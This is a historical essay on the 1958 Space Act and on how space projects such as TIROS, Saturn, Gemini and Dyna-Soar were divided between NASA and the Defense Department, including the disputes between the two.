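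Under Section 204(c), if the Administrator of NASA believes that something the Defense Department has done, proposes to do or has failed to do is "adverse to the responsibilities" of NASA, he first tries to reach an agreement with the Secretary of Defense. If they cannot agree, either man may refer the matter to the President, whose decision is final. The Secretary of Defense can use the same procedure to object to NASA's actions. Congress did not require the President to give reasons or publish the decision, and the procedure gave scientists outside the government no way to bring a case.

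Congress also created two bodies to help. One was the National Aeronautics and Space Council, a small, high-ranking policy board that the Senate wanted. It was to advise the President on his duties under section 201(e). Lyndon Johnson favored a strong council, and the White House feared that it would take over the President's authority. They broke the deadlock on July 7, when Johnson suggested to Eisenhower in a meeting that the President chair it. The other members were the Secretaries of State and Defense, the NASA Administrator, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, up to one more government official and up to three eminent private citizens.

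The House wanted regular contact between NASA and the Defense Department at a lower level, so the Act created the Civilian-Military Liaison Committee. The President chose its chairman, who could be a serving military officer. Defense and each of the three services had at least one representative, and NASA had as many as all of them combined. NASA and Defense had to use the committee to keep each other "fully and currently informed" about their space work. The committee could not settle disagreements, because that power belonged to the two agency heads and then to the President.

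The Bureau had left the committee out of its bill because it thought coordinating agencies was part of the President's ordinary work. Defense did not want the committee either. In its comments on the final bill, it suggested that Congress later remove the provision, arguing that the agencies could keep in touch better without a committee set up by law. The agencies soon bypassed the committee.

Section 302 also let the President transfer existing functions from other agencies to NASA, but not from NASA to Defense. The Bureau had proposed that for three years NASA itself should be able to take over functions related mainly to civilian space work, and would only have to report the transfers to Congress. Congress instead gave the power to the President for four years, and from 1959 it allowed itself 60 days to block each transfer.

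The Act divides space projects between NASA and the Department of Defense and does not mention the CIA. But Eisenhower had put the CIA in control of the film-return reconnaissance satellite in February 1958, so the country's most secret space project had no clear place in the division that Congress wrote.

### A camera at three resolutions

A hypothetical case shows how much the Act left to the President. Suppose that in 1959 NASA proposes a research satellite with a camera that photographs the whole Earth. The camera's resolution is roughly the size of the smallest object it can distinguish on the ground.

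At a resolution of one kilometer, the pictures show cloud systems and coastlines but are too coarse for anyone to pick out a military target. Air Force forecasters would find them useful, as would every civilian weather service. The work is not peculiar to the military and relates mainly to the study of the atmosphere, which is the first objective in section 102(c), so NASA should get it.

A camera with a resolution of one meter would let an analyst count the bombers on a Soviet airfield. Mapmakers and geologists would want the pictures too, so the work is still not "peculiar to" the military. But in 1959 the main reason to pay for such a camera would be intelligence about a possible attack. The work is therefore "primarily associated with" defense, so it falls under the exception and belongs to the Department of Defense rather than NASA.

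At a medium resolution of 30 meters, the pictures show fields, forests and rivers, but also runways, rail yards and large construction sites. NASA could argue that most users would be farmers, mapmakers and scientists, and that the Act requires it to study the peaceful benefits of space. Defense could reply that finding new missile bases is more urgent than surveying crops. It could also cite the bracketed words on research, since building even a civilian camera would teach engineers how to build a better military one. Both arguments fit the text, because Congress did not say whether the number of users or the urgency of the use should decide.

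The earlier wordings would have made Defense's case harder. Under the March draft, Defense would have had to point to a direct military requirement. Under the April bill, it would have had to tie the camera mainly to weapons or military operations, because the bill lacked the final law's broader language on national defense and research. That language helps Defense but does not guarantee that it wins.

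If the Administrator and the Secretary of Defense cannot agree, either can take the case to the President. Section 102(c)(8) calls on him to avoid unnecessary duplication, which favors a single program, but Section 201(e) lets him approve two. The Act would therefore allow him to give the camera to NASA, give it to Defense, or let each agency fly its own.

### Publication and secrecy

The President's choice would also affect what the public could see, because the Act requires NASA to publish but puts no such duty on Defense. Section 203(a)(3) requires NASA to provide for "the widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" of information about its activities and their results. This covers failures and work in progress as well as finished research. But Congress did not define "practicable" or "appropriate," so NASA would initially decide what was appropriate. Congress also set no deadline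 and named no one who could enforce the duty.

Section 303 required NASA to let the public inspect any information the Administrator obtained or developed, unless another federal law allowed or required NASA to withhold it or the government had classified it to protect national security. The rule applied to unclassified material NASA received from Defense, which was supposed to share information with it. Defense therefore had a reason to classify whatever it wanted to keep private before handing it over. NASA could not use the Act to withhold anything, even classified information, from the responsible committees of Congress.

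The Space Act was meant to have NASA and the national security agencies share information in both directions. The fifth draft had only called for discoveries of military value to go to the national security agencies. Section 102(c)(6) of the final law also calls for those agencies to tell NASA about discoveries that matter to its work. That section only states an objective, but section 204(b) requires the two sides to keep each other informed. To receive military secrets, NASA had to be able to protect them.

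Section 304 let NASA's Administrator set whatever security restrictions he thought national security required and arrange investigations of employees, consultants and contractors. If an investigation raised doubts about someone's loyalty, the FBI took over. NASA staff could see secret nuclear information if their duties required it and they met conditions set by the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA. They could also exchange it with people in the Defense Department who had the right clearance. Anyone who willfully broke NASA's rules for protecting its buildings, spacecraft or other property faced up to a $5,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

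The Space Act also gave NASA a power that military agencies had under patent law. Section 305(i) made NASA a "defense agency" for the purposes of the chapter on secret inventions, so it could ask the government to keep an invention secret and withhold the patent.

The Act therefore did not make all NASA work open or all Defense work secret. The President could give NASA the medium-resolution camera, and the government could still classify the camera's best pictures. Defense could also publish its research. NASA's control changed the default, because NASA needed a legal reason to withhold information, while the Act did not require Defense to have one.

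### Cooperation with other countries

Section 205 allows NASA to cooperate with other countries under agreements that the President makes "with the advice and consent of the Senate." Read literally, this could require a treaty for every joint project, even sharing tracking data. That would have seriously hampered an agency whose civilian status was supposed to make such cooperation easier.

Eisenhower rejected that reading on the day he signed the law. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the National Aeronautics and Space Act*, Eisenhower (1958) took the section merely to recognize that the United States could make treaties about space, not to rule out "less formal arrangements" where those were appropriate. He added that any other interpretation would raise substantial constitutional questions. The statement did not change the text, but NASA learned from it how the President who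 directed the agency would read the section.

### What remains in the law

Most of this language is still in force. In 2010 Congress restated the Act as part of Title 51 of the US Code, which compiles federal laws. The U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* (2023) keeps the 1958 wording of the military exception in section 20102, including the parenthetical on research. "All mankind" has become "all humankind." The duty to publish is unchanged in section 20112, and section 20115 keeps the wording on international agreements that Eisenhower had questioned. In practice, the less formal arrangements continued. In 1995 President Clinton let NASA's Administrator approve mutual waivers of liability in the agency's agreements with foreign governments if the State Department agreed.

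Reorganizations abolished both coordinating bodies, the Liaison Committee in 1965 and the Council in 1973, so section 20114 now requires NASA and Defense to consult each other "through the President." Either agency head can still refer a dispute to the President for a final decision. Congress later established a National Space Council, effective in 1989, with the Vice President as chair. It helps agencies resolve their differences but does not have the President's power to decide.

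The rules on access have changed more. In 1958 NASA could withhold information only if it was classified or if another federal statute provided for withholding it. In 1992 Congress added an exception to the Space Act for commercially sensitive results that NASA produces under agreements with outside partners. NASA may protect such results for up to five years if they would have counted as trade secrets or confidential business information had the partner supplied them. The exception remains in the copy of the U.S. Code that the Government Publishing Office certified in April 2026.

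## Which projects went to NASA and which stayed with defense?

NASA got the scientific satellites, the moon probes, human spaceflight, and the Army laboratory and rocket team that had launched Explorer 1. The Defense Department kept the satellites for reconnaissance, missile warning, navigation and military communications. Most projects went to the agency whose mission they served. But the Air Force lost human spaceflight, and the Army lost its rocket team, largely because neither service could show a military need for what it lost.

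The government divided space projects between NASA and defense from August 1958 to July 1960. ARPA lost projects first to NASA and then to the military services.

| Project | First owner | Owner by mid-1960 | Date of move | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human spaceflight in capsules | Air Force, then ARPA | NASA | August 1958 | Science and prestige, with no clear military need |
| Vanguard | Navy, then ARPA | NASA | October 1958 | Science |
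| Moon probes and other scientific satellites | Army and Air Force, under ARPA | NASA | From October 1958 | Science |
| Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Army | NASA, except for weapons work | December 1958 | NASA lacked satellite experts |
| TIROS weather satellite | Army, under ARPA | NASA | April 1959 | Mainly civilian use, and no military sponsor |
| Saturn rocket | Army, under ARPA | NASA | November 1959 | No military need for so large a rocket |
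| Von Braun's team | Army | NASA | March to July 1960 | The Army had lost Saturn and long-range missiles |
| Reconnaissance and missile-warning satellites | Air Force, then ARPA | Air Force | From September 1959 | Military use |
| Navigation and communications satellites | ARPA | The services | From September 1959 | Military use |
| Dyna-Soar space plane | Air Force | Air Force | Never moved | Air Force leaders wanted it most |

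### ARPA's space program

Roy Johnson and his senior staff had been at ARPA for barely a month when they had to present a budget for their first full year. According to a history that ARPA commissioned in the mid-1970s, they chose the figure of $500 million more or less arbitrarily. Congress gave them the $520 million they requested. The budget included $152 million for reconnaissance satellites, $138 million for other military space technology and $72 million for scientific satellites. Most of the rest was for missile defense.

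ARPA invented few of its space projects. It mostly chose among the services' ideas and tried to prevent them from duplicating work. The Air Force's WS-117L program combined photography, electronic eavesdropping, missile warning and the recovery of capsules from orbit. ARPA divided it into three programs: Samos for reconnaissance, Midas for detecting missile launches, and Discoverer for testing satellite techniques. Discoverer also gave the CIA a cover story for its secret CORONA satellite. ARPA supported several communications satellites and Transit, a navigation satellite especially useful for missile submarines. It also picked a few standard upper stages for rockets so that each satellite project would not develop its own.

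Even the scientific satellites had military uses. In August 1958 the United States exploded a small nuclear device high above the South Atlantic to find out whether the blast would form a band of electrons around the Earth. ARPA made sure Explorer satellites were in position to measure the effects. By the end of the year the Explorer program belonged to NASA as a scientific project.

### The first transfers

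NACA had agreed in May 1958 to leave human spaceflight with the Defense Department, and ARPA had a dozen or more proposals to choose from. The Army wanted to send a man 150 miles up on a Redstone missile and bring him down 150 miles away, which it argued could lead to a way of transporting saboteurs and messengers. The Navy proposed a glider that would inflate in orbit. ARPA preferred an Air Force plan called Man in Space Soonest. Johnson told Congress that spring that the military should not have to justify its space projects to a civilian agency, and he used putting a man in space as his example.

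In August 1958 Eisenhower assigned human spaceflight to NASA. Day points out that the Air Force had justified its plan mainly as medical research on how the body reacts to spaceflight. That was a reason to give the project to NASA once Congress had created an agency for space research. A civilian flight would also make better propaganda if the aim was prestige.

The Air Force did not fight hard for the capsule because it still had Dyna-Soar, which had wings and a pilot at the controls. Many of the Air Force's space enthusiasts considered Dyna-Soar their most important project, although it had no clearly defined mission. Robert McNamara later canceled it as Secretary of Defense.

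The next transfer came on October 1, 1958, the day NASA opened. According to the National Archives' *Executive Order 10783* (1958), Eisenhower moved Vanguard to NASA, along with ARPA and Air Force projects that included moon probes, scientific satellites and "super-thrust boosters." This went against another part of the May agreement, in which NACA had agreed to leave a very powerful rocket engine with Defense. NASA received $59.2 million from ARPA's funds and $57.8 million from the Air Force's, and budget officials were to work out the sum for Vanguard.

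ARPA was probably glad to give up the scientific satellites. It had to send the President a monthly report on them, and for many months the reports had been mostly about failures. The transfer also changed the launches less than it changed formal responsibility for the projects. NASA's first two moon probes flew on missiles with Air Force markings, according to *Sixty Years Ago, NASA Opened for Business with First Try at Moonshot*. The Army launched the first rocket with NASA's name on its side, which carried Pioneer 3 in December.

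NASA still had few people who knew how to build satellites or large rockets. The Army's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had built Explorer 1, had experts in satellites, guidance and radio communications. Eisenhower transferred it to NASA on December 3, 1958, with $4,078,250, but his order divided the laboratory's work (National Archives, *Executive Order 10793*, 1958). The Army kept whatever related "primarily to military operations and weapon system development programs," including the equipment. NASA also had to do research for the Defense Department at the laboratory as far as its own programs allowed, so the Army could give up the laboratory without losing access to its experts.

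### Project SCORE

Two weeks later ARPA launched SCORE (Signal Communications by Orbiting Relay Equipment), a satellite whose main purpose was prestige. William Godel, one of Johnson's senior staff, had proposed putting an entire Atlas missile into orbit to give the United States a satellite to rival the heavy Sputniks. The missile weighed about 9,000 pounds, but its payload was only 100 pounds of radio equipment for recording and broadcasting messages.

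Eisenhower approved SCORE in August on the conditions that nobody discuss it before the launch, that any leak would cancel it, and that the government would describe a failure as an ordinary missile test. Linda Hall Library's *SCORE* (2025) attributes the secrecy to four failed American satellite launches in a row, which had made another public failure unacceptable. ARPA's history says that 88 people knew of the project, and that Johnson later gave each of them a certificate of membership in "Club 88."

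The satellite was supposed to broadcast a recording by the Secretary of the Army. Hours before the launch, Eisenhower learned of this and decided to record a message himself. By then technicians had locked the payload, and the project manager feared that reopening it would reveal the secret. After ARPA launched the missile on December 18, the ground crew erased the first recording by radio and sent up the President's. The next day, according to the National Archives, the satellite broadcast Eisenhower expressing "America's wish for peace on earth."

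SCORE was the first communications satellite, but ARPA's own history calls it a stunt. Herbert York, ARPA's chief scientist, had opposed it and later described it as "a big empty shell." The project also shows that the civilian and military programs were not yet sorted by purpose. SCORE broadcast a Christmas message to the world, which would have suited NASA better, but Defense had the missile and had proposed the project before NASA opened.

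### How ARPA lost its space role

The services already resented Johnson's control of their projects and money. Eisenhower had ordered that only ARPA's funds pay for space projects and that officials always identify the projects as ARPA's, so the services lost much of the credit too. They sent ARPA a long list of military "requirements" that included bases on the moon and vehicles for traveling beyond it. ARPA refused to consider interplanetary projects and would not begin lunar ones before 1967.

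ARPA also told the services that it would pay to find out whether a system worked, but they would have to pay to build and operate it, probably without extra money. ARPA's staff found that this helped reveal whether a service really needed what it had requested.

In February 1959 General James Whisenand, an aide to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that the military hoped ARPA would be phased out. The services could not agree on what should replace it. The Army and Navy worried that the Air Force would dominate, so in April the head of the Navy proposed a single military space agency, and the Army supported him. In the version officials considered that summer, the agency would have reported to the Joint Chiefs, with command rotating among the services. The Air Force, which stood to gain the most if each service ran its own projects, objected.

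By this time ARPA had few allies in the White House. Johnson had publicly attacked the administration's space bill in 1958 for giving a civilian agency too much control, and Killian's office distrusted ARPA from then on. Johnson asked for $738 million for the 1960 budget year and got $455 million, then suggested in the summer of 1959 that ARPA needed about $1 billion for the following year. York had left ARPA to become the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, and he thought Defense should stop planning a separate space program and make satellites part of its other military programs.

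In September 1959 McElroy rejected the joint agency and returned military space work to the services. The Air Force would develop the rockets, and all three services would develop satellites according to their skills and main interests. About $200 million of ARPA's space money for 1960 moved to the services with the projects. ARPA's total budget fell from $520 million in its first full year to just over $200 million by the 1961 budget year, and missile defense was the largest part of what remained. The historian Michael Neufeld, in Defense Media Network's *DARPA's 60-Year Space Adventure*, thinks this was when ARPA began to turn into a "small agency for exotic ideas."

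McElroy's decision put the services back in charge of their own space projects, restoring much of what ARPA had been created to prevent. But they had less to compete over than in 1957, because NASA had taken the science and the astronauts, and the Army was about to lose its rockets.

### Saturn and von Braun's team

In August 1958 ARPA authorized von Braun's team at Huntsville to design and build a very large rocket, later named Saturn, according to DARPA's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency 1958-2018*. The team was an obvious choice for NASA, which needed people who could develop rockets, but the Army resisted. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory mainly did research, which the Army could use no matter who ran the lab. But Huntsville was a major development center that brought in a great deal of money, and it was all that remained of the Army's work on long-range missiles. The Army negotiated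 for a gradual transfer. Eisenhower disagreed but left the matter to Keith Glennan, NASA's first Administrator.

The Army's position weakened in 1959. The Air Force already had sole responsibility for intercontinental missiles, and the Army's Jupiter missile did the same job as the Air Force's Thor. York encouraged McElroy to ask why the Army was running a major rocket program at all. McElroy's September plan would have given Saturn to the Air Force, a prospect that appalled the Army. Officials then concluded that the military did not need such a large rocket, and Saturn went to NASA in November.

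The team moved to NASA between March and July 1960. Day lists 150 German scientists and engineers, 3,900 Huntsville staff and 2,500 missile and satellite technicians, but it is unclear whether these groups overlap. He writes that the Army was then "officially out of the space business."

Neither Saturn nor Dyna-Soar had a clear military mission. But Dyna-Soar belonged to the Air Force, the strongest service, and had never come under ARPA. The Army depended on ARPA to fund Saturn and had no long-range missiles left to justify a large rocket team. The services' bargaining power therefore seems to explain better than the projects' purposes why Saturn went to NASA and Dyna-Soar stayed with the Air Force.

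York also transferred a project that he expected Defense to need. In 1959 he gave NASA the Centaur, an upper stage that burned liquid hydrogen and could lift heavy satellites into high orbits. He did so reluctantly, and he insisted on assurances that NASA would pursue the work.

These transfers let NASA develop its own large rockets, while the Air Force developed rockets for the military. Eisenhower had once wanted to avoid this duplication, but Day finds little sign that it troubled the administration by 1960.

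### TIROS, a satellite with two purposes

Civilian forecasters and the military could both use pictures of clouds, so a weather satellite was hard to assign by purpose alone. The first one, TIROS, began as a television spy satellite that RCA was designing for the Army. RCA had also offered a version to the Weather Bureau, which was not interested. Around the end of 1957, the Pentagon told the Army that reconnaissance was the Air Force's job.

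Accounts differ on who thought of using the satellite for weather instead. Day's *Dark clouds* quotes Maurice Staton, an RCA manager who recalled more than 40 years later that von Braun had said, "let's look at clouds!" ARPA's history credits Roger Warner, a member of the agency's technical staff. Von Braun may have suggested the idea and Warner may have persuaded ARPA, which told the Army to go ahead in April 1958.

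The Air Force still suspected that TIROS was a disguised Army spy satellite, so the engineers had to make its camera less sharp while keeping it good enough to show clouds. The simpler, lighter camera also turned out to be more reliable. Because it made TIROS of little use for finding military targets, it settled in advance the sort of dispute that the Space Act left to the President.

Eisenhower transferred TIROS to NASA on April 13, 1959. Drew Ex Machina's *The First Weather Satellite* attributes the transfer to the satellite's value for promoting the peaceful use of space. Day adds that the White House saw weather research as mainly civilian, that the Weather Bureau had become interested, and that no military sponsor had shown a clear interest in paying for the satellite. The lack of a clear military sponsor probably made TIROS much easier to transfer than von Braun's team. A NASA-sponsored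 paper on the system's development says the change of management required no major redesign.

NASA launched TIROS on April 1, 1960, and it took about 23,000 pictures in just over two months. The military continued to help. According to NOAA's account of the project, a Navy center was to process the photographs, and Air Force, Navy and Army units were to help analyze the weather data.

The Air Force soon wanted a weather satellite of its own. When CORONA returned its first film in August 1960, clouds hid many of the targets. With a forecast, controllers could save film by leaving the camera off when clouds were expected, but TIROS flew no farther north than about 48 degrees, and Moscow is at almost 56. In December General Thomas Power, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers, asked for a weather satellite under Air Force control. He argued that the Weather Bureau would have trouble getting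 the money and would care less about the program than the Air Force did.

The government instead decided in April 1961 that NASA should develop one national weather satellite system for civilian and military users. *A History of the Military Polar Orbiting Meteorological Satellite Program* (Hall, 2001) gives the reasons why Joseph Charyk, the Air Force official who also headed the National Reconnaissance Office, was not convinced by this decision. The national system was at least two years away, and it was supposed to share data with other countries, which conflicted with the secrecy of the reconnaissance program. The existing TIROS satellites also saw the Earth at a slant and for only part of each orbit. In June 1961 Charyk asked for a plan for four small satellites. The plan he received promised a first launch within ten months.

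RCA also built these satellites. Each weighed about 100 pounds, passed near the poles, and carried a camera that pointed straight down once per rotation. The first launch failed in May 1962, but the second succeeded that August. In October, the satellite's pictures of the Caribbean helped the military plan reconnaissance flights during the Cuban missile crisis.

Charyk had meant the program to be temporary, but it became permanent after Nimbus, the satellite NASA planned for the national system, fell years behind schedule. The Joint Chiefs also said in 1963 that the national system would not meet the needs of forces in the field. In 1965 American commanders in Vietnam began using the secret satellites to decide when to send or recall aircraft. That July the program moved from the National Reconnaissance Office to the regular Air Force, and in September the Defense and Commerce departments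 signed an agreement that all but ended military participation in a single national system.

Civilian and military users needed different things, although the main argument for a single system, that it would cost less, was reasonable. Civilian forecasters wanted regular coverage that they could share with other countries. The reconnaissance program wanted pictures of particular places shortly before its cameras passed over them, and did not want the Soviet Union to know that it was looking.

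The two programs still shared technology. The Commerce Department pressed NASA to adopt the military design for its weather satellites, and the first civilian copy, TIROS 9, flew in January 1965. Nine more satellites based on the design followed between 1966 and 1969. Only a few people at the Weather Bureau had clearance to know about the military program, and the Pentagon did not publicly admit that it existed until March 1973.

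## How did NASA and the Pentagon settle their disputes?

NASA and the Defense Department settled their larger disputes through bargaining between senior officials. Congress had created the Liaison Committee to keep each side informed of the other's work, but it failed its first serious test in 1959. A board of senior officials took over its work in 1960, though the head of NASA and the Secretary of Defense still settled the hardest cases themselves.

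### Vega and Agena B

According to Day, the committee worked badly almost from the start. Day's main evidence is two upper stages, the parts of a rocket that take over when the stage below has burned out.

On December 15, 1958, NASA and Pentagon officials met to compare their plans for launch vehicles. NASA described Vega, a two-stage addition to the Atlas missile. The lower stage would burn kerosene and liquid oxygen and produce 33,000 pounds of thrust. The smaller upper stage, from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, would have an engine that could restart in space. Officers from the Air Force's Ballistic Missile Division, speaking for ARPA, described their own upper stages but left out Agena B, a new stage the Air Force was considering for payloads that included the CORONA and Samos reconnaissance satellites.

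Both projects then went ahead. On January 15, 1959, the manufacturer Convair submitted a proposal for a Vega stage. The next day the Air Force ordered Lockheed to start studying and testing a separate, restartable stage. On January 27 NASA put Vega first on its list of upper stages for the national space program, and signed contracts in March and May. In April and June the Air Force worked out the details of Agena B with Lockheed and authorized its development, again without telling NASA.

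NASA gradually learned of Agena B anyway, and in December 1959 it canceled Vega as redundant. The overlap had cost $16 million, more than a quarter of the ARPA funds NASA had received when it opened. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, put most of the blame on the Air Force for failing to inform NASA. Day's source for this finding is a June 1960 trade magazine.

The Space Act required NASA and the Defense Department to keep each other fully informed, but it gave NASA no way to find out when Defense was holding something back. NASA's Administrator could appeal to the President only about projects he had heard of, and the committee could pass on only what its members brought to it. Because NASA had described Vega openly, only the Air Force could see that it overlapped with Agena B. The Air Force also had a reason to keep quiet, since NASA might have argued that Vega made Agena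 B unnecessary.

The need to protect the spy satellites partly excuses the Air Force's silence about Agena B, since an open discussion of what the stage had to lift might have revealed something about them. But Congress had let NASA clear its staff to handle secrets, partly for exchanges of this kind. The Air Force could have told one cleared NASA official that a restartable stage was coming without saying what it would carry. It is hard to know whether the officers were protecting the satellites or their own project. Either way, the people who held the secret also decided whether to share it, and nobody reviewed their decision.

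### The Coordinating Board

In September 1960 the two agencies replaced the committee with the Aeronautics and Astronautics Coordinating Board, although the committee remained in law until 1965. NASA's history *Exploring the Unknown* reprints the agreement in a group of documents that begins with *Advanced Hypersonic Research Aircraft* (1958). A footnote to the agreement mentions a second board meeting on July 26, so the board was evidently meeting before the agreement was signed.

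The new board differed from the Liaison Committee mainly in who sat on it. The committee had no power over either agency. The board's two chairmen, NASA's deputy administrator and the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, had real authority over their agencies' programs. The agreement called for contact between "officials having the authority and responsibility for decisions." The board had no power of its own, and neither agency could outvote the other, but when the two chairmen agreed on something, each could have his own agency do it.

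The board had to meet at least every two months. It had panels on subjects such as launch vehicles and human spaceflight, and the panels' chairmen sat on the board. Project staff were to keep settling routine matters directly with one another.

These arrangements made concealment more awkward, because the official responsible for all Pentagon research now had to meet his NASA counterpart regularly, but they would not have forced the Air Force to disclose Agena B. Day finds that the board's importance varied over the years with the issue and the people involved.

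### Launches, bills and officers

The two agencies got along much better in daily work. NASA bought Atlas missiles from the Air Force and used Air Force ground stations. Navy ships recovered NASA's spacecraft, and Air Force officers held important positions in Apollo, the program to land people on the moon. In return, NASA's satellite tracking network followed spacecraft for the Defense Department, which owned nearly half of those the network tracked by 1963.

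Some early arrangements were generous to NASA. In November 1958 ARPA agreed to give $8 million toward putting a man in orbit, a project the military had just lost to NASA. The following month the Army agreed to let NASA place staff at the Huntsville rocket center and give orders directly on NASA projects. The Army commander had to warn both NASA and his own superiors if military and civilian work were about to conflict.

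A year later the agencies agreed on general rules for payment. If NASA ordered a rocket through an Air Force contract, it paid the contractor's price, and the Air Force normally absorbed the cost of administering the contract. For work in its own facilities, an agency generally charged only its direct costs, and it never charged rent or depreciation. NASA could get surplus military equipment free, paying only for shipping and handling. When a project benefited both agencies, the one supplying goods or services did not charge for its own share of the benefit.

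Because of these rules, the two staffs didn't have to argue over every bill. They could also agree on the work more easily because a launch had a date and a price, and neither agency's future depended on who provided the tracking ship.

NASA and the Pentagon still clashed. General Schriever, who by then ran Air Force research and development, resisted lending officers to NASA. NASA wanted its own launch area at Merritt Island in Florida and close control over the ships that would track Apollo, while the Defense Department expected NASA to use the military launch ranges like any other customer. Fred Boone, a retired admiral who handled NASA's relations with the Pentagon, wrote in July 1963 that these differences came "more from a lack of mutual trust than from differing concepts."

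### General White's letter

Lending officers to NASA led to a public quarrel. On April 14, 1960, General Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, ordered his staff to cooperate with NASA as fully as they could and to supply the key people it asked for, even at some risk to Air Force programs. He explained that the Air Force's future lay partly in space and that NASA "inevitably will be closely associated, if not eventually combined with the military."

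The letter leaked to Overton Brooks, who chaired the House space committee. Brooks thought it showed that White expected the military to take over NASA. The press also speculated about a merger.

Two events in early 1961 made the idea more plausible. A report by President Kennedy's space advisers, led by the scientist Jerome Wiesner, seemed to confine NASA to scientific research and leave the development of space systems mainly to the military. On March 6 Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, made the Air Force responsible for developing nearly all new military space systems. Three days later Brooks wrote to Kennedy that he did not intend to "watch the military tail undertake to wag the space dog."

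Brooks had spent 22 years on the House Armed Services Committee and was not hostile to the military. He argued that Congress had made civilian control the rule and military work an explicit exception. He thought military control would undermine American disarmament proposals and discourage private companies from investing in space. He also argued that research produces results faster when people try several approaches at once, and credited the previous three years' progress to that variety.

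At the hearings that month, White testified that his letter was only an instruction to cooperate. Schriever admitted that he was mostly to blame for it, because he had resisted the transfer of officers and White had wanted to correct him. The wording of the letter supports this account, since White told the Air Force to give NASA talent and mentioned a merger as a prediction. But the Air Force did have larger ambitions. In the same month as White's letter, its missile division finished a secret plan for a $7.7 billion moon base for 21 men. The base was to watch the Earth and might later hold weapons to bombard it. Day thinks that, given such plans and the concealment of Agena B, Air Force leaders may well have had some designs on NASA's work.

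Kennedy replied on March 23, the last day of the hearings, that it was "not now, nor has it ever been, my intention" to subordinate NASA's space work to Defense. He accepted that the services had legitimate missions in space, but he assigned NASA exploration, with or without astronauts, and the peaceful uses of space technology. He added that Wiesner had assured him the advisers did not mean to restrict NASA to science.

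Kennedy's answer settled the immediate question without changing the law or using the Act's procedure for disputes. It depended on a congressman who had obtained a leaked letter and was willing to press the President about it.

In May, McNamara and James Webb, NASA's new Administrator, gave Kennedy a joint memorandum recommending a landing on the moon before the end of the decade. They gave four possible reasons for a space project: scientific knowledge, civilian or commercial value, military need and national prestige. They called prestige projects "part of the battle along the fluid front of the cold war" and thought NASA should run the large ones. Eisenhower had rejected prestige as a reason for exploring space. Once Kennedy accepted it, NASA had a strong claim to human spaceflight, and the Air Force had to show a military need for any astronauts of its own.

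### McNamara's bid for Gemini

Gemini was NASA's second type of crewed spacecraft. NASA needed it to practice bringing two spacecraft together in orbit, which the moon landing would require. The Air Force was already supplying Gemini's launch vehicles, and in 1962 some of its officers began planning a military version called Blue Gemini.

Many people at NASA welcomed the idea because they expected Pentagon money to help the program. That November, Webb and his associate administrator, Robert Seamans, went to the Pentagon to discuss a larger military role. McNamara surprised them by proposing to merge the NASA and Air Force offices and move the whole program to the Defense Department. Wiesner, now Kennedy's science adviser, supported the proposal.

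In early January 1963 NASA officials talked the Pentagon out of a complete takeover, but McNamara still wanted joint management. Webb refused in a letter of January 16, reprinted in Exploring the Unknown. He wrote that the change would endanger the moon landing schedule and disrupt an organization that was working well. He also expected strong protests that the government was violating the Space Act. He thought foreign governments would conclude that American policy had changed, which would harm NASA's agreements with other countries and its work with universities. Finally, he argued that separate programs let the President speed up or slow down either one, and that everyone would see a combined program as military.

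Two days later, Webb told Seamans privately that joint management did not seem possible under the law. NACA had always chosen and paid for its own research, even when trying to meet the services' needs, and Webb thought joint management would end this independence. "We must keep a system that others can operate under," he wrote, since nobody knew how long he or McNamara would be in office.

The schedule argument was the strongest. Gemini had a fixed purpose and a deadline, while Defense wanted to use it to find out whether astronauts had any military value, which could take much longer. The legal argument was better against a transfer than against joint management, because the Space Act provided no procedure for a transfer but let both agencies work on the same activity.

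Webb and McNamara agreed on January 21 that NASA would keep managing Gemini. A joint planning board would make sure the flights included military experiments, and Defense would contribute money and take part in training and flight operations. Day judges that the board changed little. Some Air Force officers were probably relieved, because they had feared that taking over Gemini would give McNamara a reason to cancel their own spacecraft.

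McNamara did win one concession. The agreement barred either agency from starting a major new program of human flight in Earth orbit without the other's consent. On January 18 Webb had written that he did not see how NASA could do its job and give McNamara such a veto. Three days later he signed the agreement, which gave McNamara that veto but also gave NASA the same veto over Defense.

That summer the two men returned to the subject because both agencies were studying space stations. On August 17, Webb signed the *Agreement Between the Department of Defense and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration*, reprinted in *Exploring the Unknown*. It gave each agency 15 days to list its station studies from the past three years and report on those it was conducting or considering. Either agency could then ask to send a study to the Coordinating Board, and the other had 15 days to comment.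 If the agency heads could not settle an issue, they would jointly refer it to the President.

On this one subject, the agreement closed much of the gap the Air Force had exploited in 1959. Each agency now had to produce a list by a certain date, so leaving something out would at least have been a clear breach. But an agency could still go ahead with a study over the other's objections once the board had reported the disagreement. McNamara wanted each agency to need the other's consent, and he signed in September with reservations. He complained that NASA was about to spend $3.5 million on a station design before Defense could say what it needed. He also remarked that most coordination had so far taken place "by other means, through other channels" than the board.

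### The end of the Air Force's crewed projects

Dyna-Soar, the Air Force's space plane, had begun as a joint project with NACA. Under a May 1958 agreement, the Air Force paid for and controlled the project, with advice from NACA. The Air Force wanted to learn whether such a craft would make a good weapon, while NACA wanted research on flight at the edge of space.

The Air Force never settled on what Dyna-Soar was for. It proposed using the craft to photograph the Soviet Union, drop up to two nuclear warheads or destroy enemy satellites. Automatic spacecraft could do some of this sooner and for less money, and there was little need for another bomber. In March 1963 McNamara complained that the Air Force had concentrated on how the craft would fly and neglected what it would do in orbit. When a NASA official warned that sharing Dyna-Soar might draw NASA into weapons work and conflict with the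 Space Act, McNamara replied scornfully that he would change the law if necessary.

Gemini was cheaper and simpler than Dyna-Soar, and the military could use it to test whether astronauts were useful to them. Dyna-Soar had also become a political problem because, after the Cuban missile crisis and the nuclear test ban treaty of 1963, the administration did not want a piloted bomber in orbit. In early December an Air Force general suggested saving money by canceling Gemini instead, ignoring its part in the moon program. McNamara canceled Dyna-Soar on December 10.

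As consolation, the Air Force got money for the Manned Orbital Laboratory, a small space station that crews would reach in a Gemini capsule. At first it had no clear purpose either. By 1968 it had become a reconnaissance station with a huge camera that could distinguish objects four inches across. Officers aboard would send back information within hours or sooner, while CORONA's film could take more than a day to reach Washington.

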